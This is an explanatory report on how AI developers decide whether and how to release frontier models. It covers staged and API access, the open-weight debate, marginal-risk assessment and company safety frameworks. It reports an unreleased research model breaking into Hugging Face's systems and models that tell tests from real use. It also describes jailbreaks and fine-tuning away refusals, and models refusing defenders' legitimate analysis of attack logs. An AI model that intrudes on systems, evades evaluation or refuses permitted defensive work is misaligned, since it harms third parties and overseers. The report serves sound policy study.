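# Deciding when powerful AI models are safe to release, and who in the world gets to use them

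## What it means to release an AI model, and what has to be decided

An AI company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. For each new model, the company must decide whether to offer it to everyone, to selected users or to nobody, and if it does offer it, in what form and with what protections. The choice matters most for the strongest models, whose abilities may be new to everyone, including the people who would have to defend against their misuse.

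### Frontier models and their weights

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model handles many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes the definition as a "moving relative benchmark", so a model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones appear. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Few others can afford to build them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated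 by more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of that money goes into producing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without asking permission.

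Most people use an AI model through a system that the developer has built around it, and never handle the model's weights. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference between model and system matters because a developer can add a filter to the system without changing the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without that filter.

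### Forms of release

Public argument tends to sort models into open and closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* treats that as a false dichotomy (*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023), and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels between fully closed and fully open. One of the six, staged release, concerns timing more than form: a developer can start with a few users and widen access later under almost any arrangement. Sorted roughly by how much outsiders can do, the forms are these:

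| Form | What the developer can still do | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use (not yet a release) | Everything, including switching the model off | Nothing directly |
| Selected partners | Choose the users, monitor them, end their access | Partners apply the model to their own work; others have to rely on what they report |
| Public app | Monitor, refuse requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Use it and probe its behaviour from outside |
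| Paid service for programmers (an API) | The same | Build products on it and sometimes train a customised version |
| Downloadable weights | Publish a better version and hope that people switch | Study the model's inner workings, adapt it, remove its safeguards, run it offline |
| Weights, training data and code | The same | All of that, and examine how the developer made the model |

An AI model can affect people outside the company that built it even if it is never released. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's investigation identified IM1 as mainly responsible. IM1 was a research model that OpenAI had never released and was running with reduced safeguards in tests of hacking ability. *Who Can Say No?*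 (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases.

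In the next three forms, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests to them. This is usually called structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as controlled interfaces that let the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. If a problem turns up, the developer can update or shut down every running copy at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites this as a reason to start with a small group. The group can be very small. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and itself chose who could use it.

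Publishing the weights ends that control. Hosting sites can delete their copies of an open-weight model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. This loss of control also brings benefits. Bengio and colleagues describe developers adapting open-weight models to minority languages that large companies neglect, and users keeping sensitive data on their own machines instead of sending it to a provider. Outside researchers can also look for faults that the developer missed.

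However, some people who can download a model may be unable to run it. Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital could legally download the files but may lack the hardware to use them.

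### Dual use, safeguards and jailbreaks

Much of what makes a frontier model useful also makes it dangerous, a property known as dual use. For example, a model might find a mistake in a widely used program that would let a stranger take control of any computer running it. The programmer who maintains the software could use that finding to fix the mistake, and a criminal could use it to write an attack. Both uses depend on the same ability to find mistakes, so a developer cannot train a model to lose the harmful ability and keep the useful one.

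It is uncertain whether such a model helps defenders or attackers more. Defenders have to test a fix, distribute it and install it on the machines at risk before it protects anyone. Attackers also have work to do after finding a flaw, such as choosing a target, getting in and staying hidden, but they may need only one weak spot, while defenders have to protect a whole system. Bengio and colleagues add that the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access, which is one reason release decisions matter so much in cybersecurity.

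Because the ability has to stay, developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and sometimes verify users' identities. Each safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several, expecting one to catch what another misses.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks reword a forbidden request or split it into innocent-looking steps. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models then in commercial use, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Success rates have been falling, but as of early 2026 they were still fairly high. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can patch its own service, but if a model's weights are open, a user can retrain a copy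 until it no longer refuses, and the provider can't patch that copy. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives open-weight models more durable protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use frontier models from commercial providers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey is careful not to read too much into this single case. It doesn't show how often such refusals happen, but it does show that a safeguard can block a defender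 during an emergency.

A release decision has to judge a model together with its safeguards and intended users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The general public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Security workers vetted by OpenAI get the same model with fewer refusals, through a trusted-access programme. A smaller group, under stricter checks, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be much more capable. The levels differ mainly in what the model will do and for whom.

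### Who decides, by what criteria, and who goes without

For most of the field's history, developers have decided whether to release their own models. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and they find nothing that connects the three. Companies build the models and decide whether to release them. Independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop its release, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. This began to change in the United States in the summer of 2026, when the federal government intervened in two releases. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, regards the result as de facto licensing.

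The criteria for release are also unsettled. A decision-maker can consider how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, how well the safeguards hold, or only the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. These criteria can lead to different decisions about the same model. All of them depend on tests done before release, which Bengio and colleagues warn have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after the model is released.

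Release decisions also determine who gets no access to a model, or gets it late. A partners-only release deliberately excludes almost everyone. A public service can still exclude people through its price or eligibility rules, and open weights are of little use to people without the hardware to run them. Solaiman saw a tension between reducing risk and concentrating power, because tighter control over a model means that fewer people benefit from it and that those who do depend more on the company in charge.

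### Releasing too early and withholding too long

A developer that releases a model too early makes a harmful ability available before the model's safeguards work or potential victims have prepared. Much of the harm falls on third parties who may never have used the model, such as the customers of a company whose systems an attacker breaks into. A developer that withholds a model too long harms the people who would have put it to good use. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad, among others. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a wider release, but the harm is real. It is also harder to see than the harm from an early release, because a flaw that a volunteer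 programmer would have found with a better model goes unreported.

Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities, and Commey models how long that delay lasts for different groups. He assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, for example through a rival's release or theft. The group's average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). On average, an immediate release would add that same share of the model's usefulness to the group's abilities at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an immediate release would have added about 39 per cent of the model's usefulness to the attackers' abilities and 50 per cent to the defenders'. At those rates, withholding the model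 sets defenders back more than the attackers it is aimed at.

That does not yet justify release, because opportunistic attackers lack the means to find a substitute. Their substitution rate is close to zero, so they would gain nearly the full 100 per cent. The same increase in ability may also let attackers do more damage than it lets defenders prevent. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions, and each comes out best under some of the values he enters. Nobody has measured the central quantity, which is how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute.

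Withholding a frontier model probably does delay wider access to its capabilities, though perhaps only by months, and someone has to use that time to fix vulnerabilities. The closest available evidence is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four and five months earlier on a set of 70 narrow hacking tasks. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced with AISI's American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

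The company that decides how to release a model doesn't bear all the harm from releasing it too openly or restricting it too much. Commey points out that restricted access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, which can tempt a developer to restrict too much. Open release can win a company users and weaken a competitor while the misuse harms other people, which can tempt a developer to release too openly.

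Some of these errors are also easier to correct than others. A developer can release a withheld model next month, but it cannot take back weights it has published. This is a strong reason to try a hosted service first, although reversing a decision does not undo harm that has already happened. Closing an account does not return data that an intruder has stolen with the model's help, and releasing a model next month does not help a hospital that is attacked this month through a flaw the model would have found.

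## 2019 to 2025: staged release, access through a service, and the dispute over downloadable models

In early 2019 AI researchers routinely published their models for anyone to download. OpenAI departed from this practice on 14 February, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could continue an opening sentence for a page in fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

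### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts produced in bulk, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of the model, with 124 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the full model. It hoped few would, and that the delay would give the field time to discuss what should be published.

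In May 2019 OpenAI turned this refusal into a plan for staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that four research institutions studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI between releases. OpenAI's template contract barred partners from passing GPT-2 on or using it commercially. It also required them to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and let OpenAI block publication only on safety grounds.

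Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain measured how readily people believed GPT-2's output. In their first study a person picked out the better samples, and OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found them credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. In the second study GPT-2 wrote 300 stories at each of the three larger sizes, all continuing the first sentence of the same report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program tidied them up without a human editor. For each size, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, giving a credibility score out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed errors but explained them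 away, and although several suspected fake news, none suggested that the story had no human author.

Detection software was less useful than its accuracy figures suggest. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy, but the company estimated that a usable system would need 99.9 per cent or more. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be genuine. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be.

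OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. They found no sign of anyone writing the code to do it, but acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, showed that misuse was feasible by retraining GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of its source.

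Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics in the field, who said that OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to get media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on the withholding but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI may have been both worried about the model and pleased with the coverage, and nothing published since establishes its motives.

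MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who doubted that releasing GPT-2 in stages had helped much because the work was so easy to replicate. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who replicated it, published his version and argued that withholding the original mainly held back research on countermeasures, since such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this complaint in May by publishing about 250,000 text samples from each size of the model.

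When it released the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that the model's text seemed only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Others had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI finished its schedule anyway to give the field one complete example of a staged release. The lack of evident misuse does not show that the delay prevented harm, because smaller versions were public throughout those nine months and people seem to have done little harm with them either. This suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Solaiman and colleagues expected staging to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

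### From files to a service

OpenAI handled GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, differently. It kept the weights and, from June 2020, let approved customers send text to the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could have run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. The commercial and safety arguments both favoured the API, so it is hard to tell from the decision how much each counted.

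The service also gave OpenAI evidence about misuse that releasing GPT-2 could not. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had by then stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3, many of a kind it had not prepared for. It had worried most about political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with users role-playing racist fantasies. At first it limited the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles, then learned from a pilot that the limits barely affected violations. OpenAI published no statistics on any of this, so outsiders could not check how much misuse it had missed. Still, it could change its rules when they targeted the wrong problem, which is impossible once people are running their own copies.

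*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory behind offering access through a service. A trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does useful work. Publishing the weights gives people both, whereas a service lets them use the tool without getting the file. The developer can then apply what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because a refusal trained into a model achieves little if users can train it out.

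Shevlane thinks a developer cannot publish just enough information for good uses and hold back the rest, because anyone who knows enough to use a model for good purposes also knows enough to use it for bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built at Microsoft. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, and the rest could not use it at all. For similar reasons, Shevlane does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or harmless, and anybody could modify them.

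One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the services. Shevlane answers that governments could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, much as shops apply the legal drinking age. He adds that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do, which makes it harder for a community to set common rules. He also argues that wide availability does not always help the weak most, since an employee cannot install workplace surveillance software on the boss's computer. These are fair points about what structured access could become, but in the case he describes, OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3 and decided who met them, so the public could neither use the model freely nor help decide how others used it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed a modest remedy, a neutral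 "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report.

### Solaiman's gradient and the LLaMA leak

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, had moved to Hugging Face by 2023. She placed real systems at each of the six levels of her gradient of release:

1. Fully closed. Outsiders may not even know the system exists. Google's image generator Imagen was an example, known to the public only through pictures that Google had selected.
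2. Gradual or staged. GPT-2 was the model case.
3. Hosted. People can do little beyond what the developer's interface allows. Solaiman put ChatGPT here.
4. Cloud or API. GPT-3 began this way.
5. Downloadable. The training data and other parts may stay private.
6. Fully open. Everything is available, data and code included. BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, met this standard.

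Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies became less open with their models after GPT-2, while the most open systems came mainly from small organisations founded to be open. She treated the choice of users as a separate question, since a developer can restrict either a service or a download to selected people. She thought restricting downloads was unreliable because researchers share files within their circles. Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

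Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran into the same problem within weeks of her paper. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them without Meta's approval. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite LLaMA to show that limits on who may use downloadable weights are hard to enforce.

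The full GPT-2 had not leaked from OpenAI's partners, but there were only four of them, each under a negotiated contract, and OpenAI could give a partner a secure interface instead of the file. Solaiman and colleagues had already noted that each extra partner makes a leak more likely. A developer can probably restrict weights to chosen people only if it shares them on a very small scale. Meta stopped trying to restrict them, and in July 2023 it published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for general download.

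### The dispute over open-weight models

After LLaMA, the debate turned to whether developers should publish the weights of strong models at all. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that some highly capable models expected in the near future could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing, and that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first. It accepts that open-sourcing had done far more good than harm for most software and most AI so far. Much of the paper is about other ways to get what people value in open source. For instance, audits and deeper access for selected researchers can provide outside scrutiny, and the public can have a say in how a company runs a model without holding a copy.

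Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on what is lost with such substitutes for downloadable models. If only a few companies run the models, those companies alone decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, and a fault in one widely used model can affect every product built on it. Companies also retire hosted models, and then nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic speech, requires a model without safety filters. They also qualify the benefits of downloadable models. For example, finding out how a model acquired a bias requires its training data as well as its weights.

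On risk, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, mainly argued that critics of open models should have been measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as web search. It reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and scams, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. This finding was about missing evidence, and the researchers expected the risk itself to change as models and defences improved.

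The two papers disagree less than their supporters do. Seger and colleagues focused mostly on future models, and Kapoor and colleagues on the evidence about existing ones. A person could believe both that every open-weight model of 2024 was harmless to publish and that some later model would not be. The papers differ mainly over who should have to provide evidence when it is missing. Under the cautious view, the developer of a very capable model has to show that publishing it is safe enough. Kapoor and colleagues want those who allege a danger to show what risk the model adds.

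In July 2024, the US government took a position closer to the second. An executive order of October 2023 had asked the Department of Commerce for a report on open-weight models, which the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to gather evidence, judge it against indicators of risk and keep the ability to act later. But if the evidence of danger comes from a model whose weights are already public, the government can restrict only later models, so monitoring has to identify dangers at least one release ahead. Federal policy has stayed permissive since the report, and the review of frontier models that began in 2026 reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

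### A marginal-risk assessment, worked through

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's decision to publish the full GPT-2 in November 2019 is a convenient test case because Kreps and McCain's scores quantify at least part of the risk.

1. Specify the threat. Suppose that someone with moderate programming skills wants to flood social media with invented news and has no staff to edit it.
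2. Ask how large the risk is without the release. This person can write the stories by hand, or download the 774-million version of GPT-2.
3. Look at existing defences. Platforms already watch for signs that have nothing to do with the text, such as many accounts posting from one internet address, and these work whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.
4. Estimate what the release adds. The full model scored 6.91 for credibility and the 774-million version 6.72, so the addition is 0.19 points on a ten-point scale.
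5. Ask how hard the addition is to defend against. A simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent on text from the largest, so bigger models are harder to catch. Publishing the model helps people build better detectors, and also helps others evade them.
6. State the uncertainties. The scores come from a single news event and 200 readers per model, who were better educated than Americans in general. Nobody had retrained the model to be more persuasive. Credibility is also only a stand-in for harm, which depends on how many people see a story and what they then do.

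The assessment favours release because the addition is small and may be due to chance. But this result depends on the baseline chosen in step 2, and other baselines were available.

| Baseline | Its credibility score | What the full GPT-2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| The 355-million version, public since May | 6.07 | 0.84 |
| The 774-million version, public since August | 6.72 | 0.19 |
| A faithful replica of the full model | about 6.91, if equally good | about 0 |

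Each row is a correct answer to a different question. In November, OpenAI stressed the comparison in the middle row, whose baseline it had created by publishing the 774-million version three months earlier. If it had gone straight from the 355-million version to the full model, the same model would have looked more than four times as risky.

Small increases also add up this way. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 0.7 points to what is already public. The August step added 0.65 and the November step added 0.19, so both would pass, but together they added 0.84, more than the rule would allow in a single release. If each release may add as much as *c*, then *n* releases may add as much as *n* × *c*, and the rule doesn't limit the total. With several developers, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little to everyone else's. The rule therefore also needs a limit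 on the total, either a baseline that stays fixed or a level of ability that no open-weight model may reach.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested it before release. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would retrain the model, so they retrained gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker might, and measured the result.

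The team assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. One round of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making the model less capable. Further training, with tools such as a web browser, aimed to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The team then compared the retrained versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts.

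In biology, the result again depended on what the retrained gpt-oss was compared with. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and trailed it on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It outscored human experts on one set of written questions but fell well short of them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

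Retraining helped much less with hacking, where every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold at which its own rules require stronger safeguards, so a model that mostly trailed o3 was probably below it too. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

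The comparisons are biased in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from the public o3 with jailbreaks. If jailbreaking o3 was slow or unreliable, attackers could get less from it than the comparison assumes, so gpt-oss gave them more additional help than the comparison shows. The paper also lists small training sets, simple tools and test questions that were mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, all of which could make the worst case look milder than it is. Outside groups gave feedback, but OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release.

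OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Other researchers have found that removing such material thoroughly gives durable protection, so only reducing it evidently does much less.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open-weight releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk without any single release standing out, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They added that even small open-weight models might cross the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

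### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier changes quickly, so assessments like OpenAI's soon go out of date. In hacking, the lag has been shrinking, and AISI measured it at four to five months on narrow tasks in July 2026. That measurement was about five months old by December, but it supports an estimate of several months for hacking in late 2026. The estimate may not hold for biology, or for long operations where a model has to work unaided.

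Measuring the lag in months can also mislead. AISI counted from the dates on which companies released their closed models, so if a company holds a model back for half a year before releasing it, an open-weight rival may seem much closer to the company's best work than it is. When progress is fast, four months can also separate a model that fails at a task from one that does it reliably.

A short lag between closed and open models is a reason both for and against publishing weights. If a better closed model is already available, the open one seems to add little. But the closed model comes with monitoring and refusals, which the open one will soon lack.

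## 2023 to early 2026: companies write their own release thresholds

A hosted model's monitoring and refusals protect people only if the developer has them working before release. OpenAI had decided on safeguards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 one model at a time. In September 2023 Anthropic published a general policy that set out what protections future models would need, depending on their abilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

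### If-then rules

Each company promised to test new models for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It treats these abilities as capability thresholds. If the tests can't rule out such an ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before releasing the model, or hold it back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared components.

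To keep the promise, a company must rule out a dangerous ability, and tests can easily miss one. A tester who gets no dangerous help from a model may have asked badly, and someone else may later get more out of it. The company therefore needs a margin between what its tests find and the threshold. Anthropic at first required a warning early enough that a model with six times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) would still be below the threshold. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to predict the right margin. From then on, Anthropic's staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

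### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release in two situations. If a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, the company's existing protections, called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), were enough. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could release it with the stronger ASL-3 protections.

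Claude Opus 4 didn't clearly fit either description. Anthropic had run a trial in which people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, compared with 42 per cent for those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for those with Opus 4. The margins of error were wide, and someone with a written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon. Anthropic had been able to show that every earlier model was safely below the threshold. It could not show this for Opus 4, though the trial did not prove that the model had passed the threshold.

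Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, announcing that it had not determined whether the model needed them. It released Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2. Waiting for proof would have meant delaying Opus 4 for more research or releasing it with weaker protections in the meantime. If the ASL-3 protections were unnecessary, they wasted some money and made the model wrongly refuse some biology questions, but leaving them out when they were needed could have caused irreversible harm.

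The company had also had time to prepare. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, reproduces plans from October 2024 for four layers of protection against misuse:

1. Access controls, with adjusted safeguards for vetted users.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers as they pass and can block them.
3. Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
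4. A procedure for finding new jailbreaks and patching them quickly.

ASL-3 also required better security against theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed this requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows how easily a company can alter its own standard just before it has to meet it.

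OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the company's biological threshold without definitive evidence that it had. In both cases the if-then rule worked roughly as intended, and uncertainty led to more protection.

### The three frameworks in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company now argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

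| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that escapes control |
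| Levels | One threshold each for known weapons, new weapons, sabotage and automated research | "High" and "Critical" for each risk | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier warning levels for some risks |
| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ in whom the model helps. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. At the second threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require the fourth of the research institute RAND's five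 security levels. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

The threshold for automated research has been harder to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

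None of Anthropic's thresholds concerns hacking, so the company went beyond what they required when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Neither the board nor the trust has a routine veto, but both must approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk.

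OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model's ability as High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

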